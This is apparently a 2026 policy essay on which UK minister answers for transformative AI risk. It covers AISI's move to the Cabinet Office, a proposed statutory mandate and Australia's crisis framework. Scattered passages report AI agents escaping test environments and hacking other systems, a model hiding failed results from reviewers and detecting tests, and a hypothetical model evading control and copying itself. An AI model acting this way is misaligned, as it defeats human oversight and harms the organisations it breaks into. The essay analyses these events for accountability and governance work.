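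The fact sheet that redistributed DSIT's work does not mention cyber security, the one area where AI was already causing regular damage. DSIT had been responsible for cyber policy for business. Other responsibilities for cyber security did not change. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for which the foreign secretary is accountable. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, works in both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. Several ministers therefore had an interest in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

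### The case for the change and its critics

The government argued that technology and innovation underpin industry, culture and public services, rather than being separate sectors of the economy. It therefore wanted to place each function in the department where it would do most for growth. The government moved AI to the Cabinet Office because it thought spreading the technology through the civil service was urgent. It gave no separate safety reason for moving AISI, which it listed alongside strategy and adoption as something the Cabinet Office needed for this "step change".

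Narayan later gave a different reason for one part of the arrangement, his seat at cabinet, which he linked to keeping the country safe. Both reasons may be sincere, but the founding document gives only growth and better services, and a future minister who neglected safety could cite it in defence.

Dunlop thought the whole change was a mistake. DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and digital government. Narayan now had "split responsibilities between two departments", neither of which hosted the Government Digital Service, whose engineers build AI tools for the public sector. Dunlop expected coordination among three departments with broad remits to be much harder than it had been within one. She also expected staff to lose time to another reorganisation just as DSIT was recovering from the last.

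Wilson (2026) raised similar worries in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, counting four departments with some responsibility for AI and predicting that Burnham would regret the change. Dunlop counted three, and the difference may depend on whether one counts the prime minister's new office separately. That uncertainty lends some support to the complaint that the arrangement is hard to follow.

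The critics are most convincing about AI in public services. In 2024 the auditors objected that the Cabinet Office and DSIT shared this work without a clear owner. The Cabinet Office now leads on adoption, so there is less confusion. But many of the engineers work for Nandy's department, so the Cabinet Office has to rely on another minister for much of its expertise.

Their case is weaker for severe risk. DSIT had a capable testing institute, but by Dunlop's own account it struggled at first to influence other departments, and none of its secretaries of state could overrule the Treasury or the Home Office, as the prime minister can. In the move, AISI did lose a secretary of state whose main subject was technology, since Haigh also has to run the rest of the Cabinet Office.

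Some practical details were still out of date months later. On 30 November 2026 the institute published its warning to the prime minister on a website that still described it as part of DSIT. The error is trivial for people who work in government, but it matters slightly more to an engineer at an AI company who wants to report something alarming and finds a link to a department that no longer exists.

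### Narayan's autumn

The new post drew questions from Parliament almost at once. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She also raised a possible conflict of interest because Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

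Later that month the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Narayan about a letter on AI regulation that he was said to have sent to the cabinet. Narayan (2026) replied that he had sent no such letter but had published an article in *The Times*. He added that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them.

AISI meanwhile had trouble getting models to test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute had no legal right to demand access, even after its move to the centre of government.

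Narayan's public position on extreme risk shifted during these months. At the Labour Party conference in late September, he said that people should take warnings from inside the laboratories seriously and that testing was "clearly insufficient", according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). He worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions, but he thought it took some large logical leaps to see these as threats to human survival.

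A few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster. Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism". His wish was understandable, because he works in both the department that houses the testers and the one that promotes the industry.

On 12 October Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London that was mostly about safety. He promised to use every power the government had and to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI is larger, with over a hundred technical experts.

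AISI has weaker powers than the factory inspectors, who could enter a mill and enforce the law against its owner. AISI can do neither to an AI company. Britain in 2026 had the expert staff that reformers lacked before 1833, but it had no equivalent of the factory law that already existed then. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

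By 2 December Narayan sounded more worried. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported him suggesting that he was concerned about extinction. He had received new evidence in between, and a minister ought to respond to new evidence. But his list of duties had not changed, and nothing in the published description of the post would prevent his successor from complaining about doomerism again.

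### The letter of 29 November

The new evidence was a four-page letter to Burnham, dated Sunday 29 November, from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Downing Street published it the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development.

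In their letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They argued that as AI systems do more of the work of building new ones, progress may accelerate and people may become less able to monitor the systems doing the work. Either change would be manageable by itself, but together they would leave people less able to find a problem and with less time to do so.

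Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra support the monitoring part of the argument. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Unexpectedly, that figure rose to 51 per cent when it could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In 85 per cent of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

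De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also thought it highly uncertain how far AI could improve itself without human involvement.

Burnham went slightly further when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. After reading out the passage about self-improvement, Burnham said the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own. This makes them more useful for accountability, since he cannot later say he was only passing on his advisers' opinion.

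He set out four principles for an international agreement, which he called a Manchester Compact and wants to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts examine whether developers are managing the risks.
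- **AI for good.** The public gets the benefits, and dangerous models stay out of the wrong hands.

Burnham told the committee that the outside experts might work inside the AI laboratories. The written version from the Prime Minister's Office left this out, though it would have demanded the most from the companies. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he told MPs that even people in the laboratories were worried about the lack of guardrails.

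He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This goes further than the resilience committee set up after Covid-19, which neither the prime minister nor the deputy prime minister chaired. Britain now has an AI minister, a cabinet committee on AI and a head of government who has taken up the subject personally.

However, Burnham mostly made requests of companies. He asked them to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent testing. He also promised to pass a cyber security and resilience bill, which tightens rules for essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. The bill would help protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it would not stop a developer from losing control of a model.

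Still, the government acted on the letter within a day. The letter reached the prime minister directly, and he published it and read parts of it to MPs. This could also have happened if AISI had still been in DSIT, but there would have been two more ministers between AISI and the prime minister.

### Who would answer if a warning went unheeded

Suppose AISI writes again in 2027 to report that a developer is about to train a model that nobody can reliably control, and recommends that ministers stop the training. They do nothing, and the model causes serious harm. MPs then ask which minister should have acted.

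Narayan would probably face the questions first. His title covers the subject, and committee chairs already write to him about it. But he runs neither of his departments, and the *Ministerial Code* makes the minister in charge of a department solely accountable for its powers. He attends cabinet, so he could have argued for action there, but collective responsibility would prevent him from telling Parliament whether he did. A minister from another part of the government would have to answer for him in the Lords.

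Haigh has the strongest formal claim to be the responsible minister. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, and she is the minister in charge of it. She would have to explain whether the institute had enough staff, whether its report reached the right people and what the department did next. But AISI has no power to stop a model, so she could accurately say that her department had tested the model and passed on the warning, and that it had no legal authority to do more.

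Reynolds has a weaker connection. He is responsible for the business department, where Narayan also works, and for the power to block foreign takeovers. If the dangerous developer had been a British company that he let a foreign buyer acquire, he would have a lot to explain. Otherwise he could reasonably say that AISI is not his responsibility.

Burnham would find it hardest to say that transformative AI risk was someone else's responsibility. AISI's directors addressed their first warning to him, he read it to MPs, and he chairs the committee that would decide how to respond to the next one. He also announced that humans must remain in control. But these are political commitments, and his successor could disband the committee without breaking any law.

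The answer also depends on what exactly went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who would answer first | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AISI lacked staff, or its warning got lost | Haigh | How much of this she has delegated to Narayan |
| The cabinet committee discussed the warning and did nothing | Burnham | Who on the committee wanted to act |
| Britain had no law to stop the model | Narayan, who promised to legislate where necessary | Which department should have prepared the bill |
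| A foreign buyer acquired a dangerous developer | Reynolds | Whether anyone had to ask AISI's opinion first |
| The harm came through a cyberattack | Probably Jarvis or Haigh | Who inherited DSIT's cyber security work |

AISI appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October beside senior civil servants, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such officials can describe what they found and when they reported it. But by convention they give evidence on behalf of ministers, so they could not be expected to tell MPs that a minister had been wrong to overrule them.

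The documents show AISI's place in government, which ministers hold which titles and who chairs the committee. They do not name a minister who must reply to AISI's warnings or set a deadline for the reply. The third row of the table probably shows the most serious gap, because every minister involved could truthfully say they had stayed within the law, and the model would still have been released.

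Burnham could close several of these gaps without legislation. Dunlop urged him in July to demand clearer responsibilities if he wanted the new structure to last. Under the *Ministerial Code*, Burnham already decides which minister gets a function that crosses departments. He could also publish a page stating who receives AISI's warnings, who must respond and who prepares any bill. Parliament would still have to grant a legal power to stop a dangerous model.

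## Writing the duty, with powers, money and scrutiny

In an afternoon, Burnham could publish a page assigning AISI's warnings to a minister, and his successor could delete it just as quickly. How long a responsibility lasts depends largely on who has to agree to drop it.

### Titles, letters, decisions and laws

| Instrument | Who can read it | Who can change it | If the minister ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
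| Job title | Everyone | The head of government | Nobody can show that the minister broke a duty |
| Mandate letter | Everyone, if the government publishes it | The head of government | The head of government can complain, and opponents can quote it |
| Cabinet decision | Usually only ministers and officials | The cabinet | Colleagues can object in private |
| Duty in statute | Everyone | Parliament | Parliament, and sometimes a court, can demand compliance |

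A job title is the quickest way to assign a minister responsibility. Narayan's title is useful because people know whom to write to about AI. But a title doesn't specify a result the minister must achieve, so nobody can use it to prove that the minister has failed.

A mandate letter, in which the head of government tells a minister what to achieve, is more specific. As Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau began publishing each minister's letter in 2015, so journalists and opposition MPs could compare the instructions with the results. Ontario's premier refused to release his letters, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the refusal because the letters would reveal cabinet's deliberations. A secret letter may still influence a minister, but parliament can't use it to judge whether the minister has done what the letter asked.

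A cabinet decision can commit ministers who would ignore a letter addressed to another minister, so it is a good way to make, for example, the interior and health ministries lend their experts. But the public rarely sees the decision, and the cabinet can reverse it without telling anyone.

A duty in statute takes longest to create, and its strength depends on the verb. A minister who must "have regard to" a danger only has to think about it, while one who must report on it has to publish something by a certain date. The strongest duties require a result, though parliament can remove even those. In 2010 Parliament gave a British secretary of state a duty to ensure that child poverty fell below set levels by 2020. Forecasts soon suggested that the country would miss the targets, and in 2016 a new government persuaded Parliament to abolish them. To do so, ministers had to act in public and win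 a vote, which is much harder than rewording a letter.

A government can combine these by publishing a letter on the minister's first day, getting cabinet to agree on staff and information within weeks, and putting the duty into law when parliament has time.

### The Climate Change Act

The *Climate Change Act 2008* is the best British precedent, because it makes one minister responsible for a distant result that depends on many departments. Section 1 makes it "the duty of the Secretary of State to ensure" that by 2050 net greenhouse gas emissions are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. "Net" means that the country can subtract the greenhouse gases that its forests and other methods remove from the air. The government raised the target from 80 per cent in June 2019, with Parliament's approval.

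No minister from 2008 was likely to be in office in 2050, so the *Climate Change Act 2008* also requires the secretary of state to set a carbon budget, which is a limit on total emissions, for every five-year period from 2008–2012 onwards. The secretary of state must then keep the country within it. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it starts, so most inherit limits that somebody else chose. They must also prepare policies to meet the budgets and present these to Parliament. They publish a statement of emissions every year and a final one for each period. If the country exceeds a budget, the minister must report on how it will make up for the excess in later periods.

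The Act created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts with its own staff. It advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June every year. The government must reply to the report's points by 15 October. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they have to publish their reasons if they change the 2050 target in a way that it didn't recommend.

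This annual exchange is probably the most useful part of the Act for anyone designing an AI duty. The minister can't later claim ignorance of a problem the committee reported, and MPs can compare each year's reply with the last.

The duty also outlasted the department that first held it. Gordon Brown created the Department of Energy and Climate Change in October 2008, a month before the Act became law, and Theresa May abolished it in July 2016. Nobody had to amend section 1, because "the Secretary of State" can mean any minister who holds that rank. May's new business department took over the duty, and the order setting the fifth carbon budget became law that month. When Rishi Sunak broke up the business department in 2023, the duty passed to a new energy secretary, and the committee continued its work through both reorganisations.

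Such flexible wording has a drawback for AI, because several ministers are secretaries of state and the statute doesn't identify which one has the duty. In 2016 it was clear which department had taken over climate policy, but after the changes of July 2026, people could have argued for months over who had inherited an AI duty. The prime minister should therefore have to publicly name the minister responsible.

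### What the courts enforced

Campaigners can ask the High Court to decide whether a minister has obeyed the Act. In 2022 Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project won a case against the government over its Net Zero Strategy of October 2021. Officials had not told the minister who approved the strategy how much each policy was likely to cut emissions. The strategy also left out the fact that the policies officials could quantify would deliver only about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. The judge ordered the government to produce a new report.

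The government's replacement plan, published in March 2023, also failed in court. In May 2024 another judge found that the minister had assumed departments would carry out their policies in full, without proper information about the risk that they wouldn't. The government published a third plan in October 2025, four years after the first.

The judges mostly examined how ministers had reached their decisions, and left ministers to decide how ambitious a policy should be. In 2018 a judge refused permission for a case claiming the 2050 target was too weak. In 2022 the court rejected the argument that the quantified policies had to add up to 100 per cent. The Act sets no penalty for a minister who misses a budget, so a court would usually only declare that the minister had broken the law and order a new plan.

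Still, the cases established that a minister has to see the evidence, including the inconvenient parts, before deciding. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for officials to leave a bad test result out of a minister's briefing. But four years is too long to wait for a lawful plan for AI, so courts can only supplement quicker methods of scrutiny.

### Counting tonnes and judging AI risk

Britain's first carbon budget was 3,018 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, so after 2012 statisticians could calculate whether the country had met it. Britain met that budget and the next two, helped by a recession, a pandemic and the decline of coal.

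AI risk has no such unit. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median among people with a record of accurate forecasts was 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion barely changed either group's view. A minister with a legal duty to keep that chance below 1 per cent would be failing by the first estimate and succeeding by the second. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, the first being that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

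The part of the Climate Change Act that covers adaptation is closer to the problem of AI than the part that covers emissions. Adaptation means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a changing climate, and like AI risk, it can't be reduced to one number. Ministers must assess the risks every five years and publish a programme of objectives in response. The results have been worse than for emissions. In 2024 the High Court rejected a claim that the objectives were too vague to be lawful, and in 2025 the Climate Change Committee did not rate delivery as good for any of the outcomes it examined. So a government can't expect much from an AI duty that copies this procedure without a numerical target.

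Some things related to the risk can be counted, such as how many of the most capable models AISI tested before release, how many days ministers took to answer a warning, and when the country last held an exercise. A minister could do well on all of these while the danger grew, so an outside body should regularly check whether the measures are still useful.

The verb "ensure" also suits emissions better than AI. British law applies to British power stations, but American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models, largely beyond Britain's legal reach, so a British minister can't guarantee what they will do. A duty to take all reasonable steps is weaker, but a minister could fulfil it, and MPs could ask which steps the minister had not taken.

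The timetable would also have to be faster, because an expert report in June and a reply in October would be little use against a threat that changes as quickly as AI-assisted cyber attacks. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of these attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript that Byrne published. The Straits Times reported that Burnham also said AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

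### An American duty to assess

The US Congress tried a much weaker duty in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The law covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies, including AI. Its definitions, which Pielke sets out in *Global Existential Risks*, separate human extinction from a broader group of global catastrophes.

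As introduced in June 2022, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have created an interagency committee. The final text, on the official site govinfo, instead made the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating an assessment. That was an improvement because Congress could question two named officials. PolicyRisk's *Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* lists many others they had to work with, including the White House, the FBI, NASA and the Treasury.

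PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823* gives the deadline as one year from 23 December 2022, with a new report every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next thirty years. RAND, a research organisation, prepared the first one for the department, which published it at the end of October 2024, ten months late. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. AI could cause harm itself and worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but the evidence about AI was especially uncertain.

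The law required officials to write a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test it in an exercise, but it didn't require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. Donald Trump took office less than three months after the assessment appeared. In 2025 he talked of abolishing FEMA, which had at least three temporary heads that year. His administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, one of the bodies the law requires to take part. By December 2026 no American official had a general duty to reduce the AI risk that the assessment described.

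The next assessment isn't due until December 2033. Ten years between assessments is reasonable for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI. A better law would require an update at least once a year and make a named official respond to it.

### What the minister needs

An accountable minister needs information from AI companies more than anything else, and should be able to inspect a dangerous product without having to persuade its maker. In Britain, access still depends on persuasion. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks talking to the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to models. The talks included a gathering that the King held for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. They had some success, as AISI was by then testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

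The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The minister therefore needs a legal right to have models tested, including those a company uses only internally, and to be told about serious incidents. The quickest way to create these rights may be the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could help people understand loss-of-control risks and report near misses.

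Information is only useful if the minister has technical staff who can tell when a company is wrong. Such staff can also do practical work between emergencies. For example, government cyber experts used AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments. Regular results like these make it easier to defend a budget, which offices that prepare for rare disasters often struggle to do.

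The budget should be separate, so that MPs can see if the government cuts it. If the money is part of a department's general spending, officials can move it to something more urgent without telling anyone outside the department.

The minister also needs regular intelligence briefings. In October 2026 the head of MI5 said publicly that hostile groups were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. The details that would help a minister decide what to do are presumably secret, and security agencies are cautious about sharing them with a ministry that mainly deals with businesses.

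Finally, the minister needs a right to bring matters to cabinet. The prime minister controls the agenda, so a minister who only has a right to attend can sit through months of meetings without AI coming up.

### A model mandate

The clauses below are a draft for a parliamentary country. The time limits are suggestions, and the draft leaves out emergency powers.

1. The prime minister must publicly name one cabinet minister as accountable for transformative AI risk. Whenever the post is empty, the prime minister holds it.
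2. The minister must take all reasonable steps to assess, prevent and prepare for catastrophic harm from AI. This includes biological attack, cyberattack, loss of human control, seizure of power and sudden economic disruption.
3. The minister must publish a yearly list of who is responsible for each danger in each phase, from anticipation to recovery. The minister is responsible for anything that has no other owner.
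4. Developers of the most capable models must let the government's testing institute examine them before release and before extensive internal use. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
5. Other ministers must answer the accountable minister's requests for information within ten working days. The minister may put a refusal, or anything else covered by the duty, on cabinet's agenda within seven days.
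6. If the testing institute sends a formal warning, the minister must reply in writing within fourteen days, or within two days if the institute marks it urgent. The reply must explain what the government will do, or why it will do nothing. The minister must publish the warning and the reply, or show them to a parliamentary committee that can read secret documents.
7. The government must ask parliament for this money separately. The department's accounting officer must state each year whether the staff and money are sufficient.
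8. The minister must hold a national exercise at least every two years. An independent body must report to parliament each year on the minister's performance, and the minister must reply within two months.

Clause 3 is the most important because it gives the minister a personal reason to look for gaps. To avoid responsibility for a danger, the minister has to find a colleague who will accept it. Under clause 6, the institute might hesitate to send formal warnings because each one would cause a political row, or it might send too many to protect itself. The independent body should check for both problems.

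A prime minister could publish most of this immediately as a mandate letter. Clause 4 needs a law because a letter can't bind companies. An independent body also needs one, so that ministers can't close it at will. If parliament enacts the whole mandate, courts will find clause 6 easier to enforce than clause 2, because it is much easier to judge whether a reply was late than whether a minister's steps were reasonable.

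No minister is well placed to stop people inside the government from seizing power, so parliament should also let the testing institute and the independent body warn it directly.

### Committees, auditors and outside experts

MPs cannot question the responsible minister until they know who it is. On 3 August 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy about the break-up of DSIT. The government had published the broad division of the department's work in July. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that Onwurah asked whether a media list of where each team would go was accurate, when the moves would be complete, and when ministers' full portfolios would be public. She thought that spreading technology policy across government "has merit" but could lead to "vital issues slipping down the agenda". One of her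 examples was the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face.

Onwurah asked for an answer by 21 August, but the UK Government's reply is dated 8 September, 18 days late. MLex (2026) reported that the government admitted it had still not settled which departments would hold a small number of policy areas and corporate functions, more than seven weeks after the change. The ministers also explained that the business department had kept the parts of AI policy that cover growth, innovation and infrastructure.

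The letter therefore made the government put useful facts on record, but it couldn't make ministers decide faster. Onwurah's committee had seen this problem before, when it found that moving the Government Digital Service into DSIT in 2024 had caused operational delays, as Civil Service World reported.

In her next letter, Onwurah asked about AI safety and Matt Clifford's two jobs, and requested a reply by 18 September. Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA two days after she sent it, but stayed until November while the government looked for a successor. The science minister met the deadline but answered only the questions about Clifford, and wrote that Narayan would reply separately about AI safety (McDonald, 2026). Splitting the reply was correct because the two subjects belonged to different ministers, but it meant Onwurah had to pursue two answers.

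Parliament, too, has divided its work on AI. The science, business, human rights and culture committees all examined AI in the autumn of 2026. The culture committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, had to ask in *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister was now responsible for that subject. A committee, like a department, can be less vigilant when others are examining the same issue, so Parliament could name one committee to lead on transformative AI risk.

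Committees can at least get a formal answer. The government has two months to reply to a committee's report (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The business committee published its list of ten gaps on 18 November, so ministers should respond by about 18 January 2027. After Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the government published his two-page letter the same evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

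Auditors are slower but keep returning to a subject. The National Audit Office investigates, the Public Accounts Committee questions the accounting officer and makes recommendations, and the government has to answer each recommendation. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* includes an example about asylum, another problem that several departments share. The National Audit Office reported in December 2025, and in June 2026 the committee concluded that departments still did not "have a grip" on asylum as a whole system.

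The Public Accounts Committee also checks whether departments keep their promises. In May 2026 DSIT told the committee that one recommendation on AI in government would be complete in the autumn instead of January. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, the department attributed the delay to "considerable change" in strategy and organisational structures. Burnham abolished DSIT two months later, and the promise passed to its successors, who could reasonably ask for more time because of another reorganisation.

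Neither MPs nor auditors are likely to know whether a particular model is safe, so they need independent experts. AISI has the knowledge, but its directors work for the department they might need to criticise, and it was the prime minister who chose to publish their letter of 29 November. A body like the Climate Change Committee could publish without permission. The Office for Superintelligence that Ed de Minckwitz proposed might do this job if Parliament gave it a statute. It would also need a legal right to see the companies' evidence. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of what an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Outsiders who depend on a company's consent can't know how much those redactions matter.

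### Signs that a responsibility exists only on paper

Ministers have reasons to prefer a vague responsibility. Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that politicians and officials often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because people tend to notice losses more than gains. He described three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. Officials can try to influence how people see events, with excuses or a well-timed distraction. They can change who is responsible, by delegating, sharing the work or reorganising. They can also change the policy, by sticking to rigid procedures or avoiding any decision that could go wrong.

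Responsibility for AI is particularly easy to shift, because so many departments and companies contribute to each outcome. Hood didn't consider all blame avoidance harmful, since fear of blame can also make people keep good records and fix hazards. A well-written duty uses that fear by making it safest for the minister to answer the warning and close the gap.

Outsiders can look for several signs that this isn't happening:

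- **Nobody will say who holds the post.** On 4 August 2026 Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that the business department had repeatedly declined to confirm who the science minister was. Two weeks of confusion after a change of government is fairly normal. A vacancy of many months, like the one George W. Bush left in the post for weapons of mass destruction, shows that the head of government doesn't want the job done.
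- **The government has held no exercise.** In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that officials were still developing plans for AI agents that cause serious harm, so they didn't yet have a finished plan to rehearse. If that is still true a year later, the plan is probably nobody's priority.
- **Warnings get no written reply.** A meeting or a sympathetic speech is a poor substitute, because nobody can check afterwards what the minister agreed to do.
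- **Deadlines keep moving.** One delay may have a good explanation. A recommendation that gets a new date after every reorganisation probably has no owner.
- **Departments send questions to each other.** MPs can test this by putting the same written question to every department involved. If each replies that the matter is for another, nobody is responsible for it.
- **The minister has never changed anybody's mind.** A minister who has held the post for a year should be able to name a decision that another department or a company made differently as a result. One who can't probably has little more than a title.

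## Deciding who leads when an AI emergency begins

A minister who fully carries out a good mandate may still be the wrong person to run an emergency. Whoever leads the response has to borrow staff from other departments and tell the public what to do, sometimes at night. A minister with a small policy team may have no operations room and no overnight staff.

The minister may also have a reason to misjudge the danger. If government testers examined the model that is now causing harm, and the minister told parliament it was safe, the minister will be embarrassed to admit that the model is at fault. But the minister also knows the developers and employs people who can tell whether a company's explanation is plausible, and whoever leads the response will need those people within the first hour.

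A government could reasonably put either the AI minister or an emergency minister in charge, but it should choose before an emergency begins. At the start, officials know very little about what is happening, and ministers may compete to lead a response that looks likely to succeed or avoid one that doesn't. Choosing in advance also gives one minister a reason to prepare.

### Australia's table of hazards

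Australia has already made this choice for most kinds of emergency. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)* has a table with 14 entries, covering hazards such as natural disasters, terrorist attacks and space weather. Each entry names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official, and almost all list a national plan. Two entries matter most for AI:

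| | Cyber incidents | Novel or ambiguous hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Lead minister | Minister responsible for cyber security | Minister responsible for emergency management, until the government agrees on a more suitable one |
| Coordinating agency | Department of Home Affairs, through its National Office of Cyber Security | National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), on the same terms |
| Senior official | National Cyber Security Coordinator, or another deputy secretary | NEMA's deputy coordinator-general for emergency management and response, on the same terms |
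| National plan | Australian Cyber Response Plan | None |

The lead minister advises the prime minister and the cabinet's National Security Committee, coordinates colleagues, acts as the main spokesperson and records decisions. Before any crisis, the lead minister must make sure the portfolio has enough staff and knows the relevant laws. Other ministers keep their statutory powers, and their officials still report to them, so the lead minister can ask a colleague to use a power but can't use it on the colleague's behalf. In the most severe crises (Tier 4 in the framework), the prime minister becomes lead minister unless he delegates the role, and NEMA coordinates.

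The best feature of the table is that the emergency minister leads by default. Somebody is then in charge from the first minute, even if nobody understands the problem yet, and the minister can hand over later.

The framework is less clear about when the default applies. The table defines a novel hazard as one that "has not been anticipated" and that no existing crisis plan can deal with. But the Australian Government discussed AI incidents in its national plan of December 2025, so on a strict reading the loss of control of an AI system would not count as novel. A separate passage on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's list of roles also makes NEMA the default when the framework doesn't designate anyone for the hazard. Officials would probably follow this more sensible wording, but a minister wanting to avoid the job could cite the table's definition.

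### Whether an AI incident is a cyber incident

The default applies only if no other entry fits, and the cyber entry will often seem to fit. It covers unwanted or unexpected events that could affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of a network, a system or the information in it. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, argued in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026) that AI incidents do not fit this definition. If an AI system guides somebody through making a biological weapon, nobody has broken into anything. If a model evades its operator's control and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from a compromised system. The group warned that using cyber arrangements for such events would leave it unclear who leads, bring the wrong people to the meeting and give them the wrong plan.

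The weapon example shows a gap in planning more convincingly than a gap in leadership. In the table, the home affairs minister already leads on terrorist incidents, and in 2026 Tony Burke was minister for both home affairs and cyber security. He would therefore lead whether officials chose the terrorism entry or the cyber security one, though neither covers how to deal with the model.

Whether the cyber definition fits the second example depends on how the model spreads. The definition fits well if the model breaks into a hospital's servers, because it has then compromised a system, but a model that pays for servers like any other customer may not have compromised anything.

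Good Ancestors wanted the government to list AI as a separate hazard and write a plan for it. Emergency officials would get to know developers, data centre operators and safety institutes before they needed their help. The plan would also specify who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating the affected systems. It would identify what else might stop working as a result. This preparation would be valuable even if the cyber minister remained in charge.

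### What the first incidents looked like

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the Australian case, an unreleased OpenAI model was doing research on the internet when its "mis-aligned activity" caused a cyber incident, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for its review. The direct harm was small, and the government learned of the incident months later from OpenAI.

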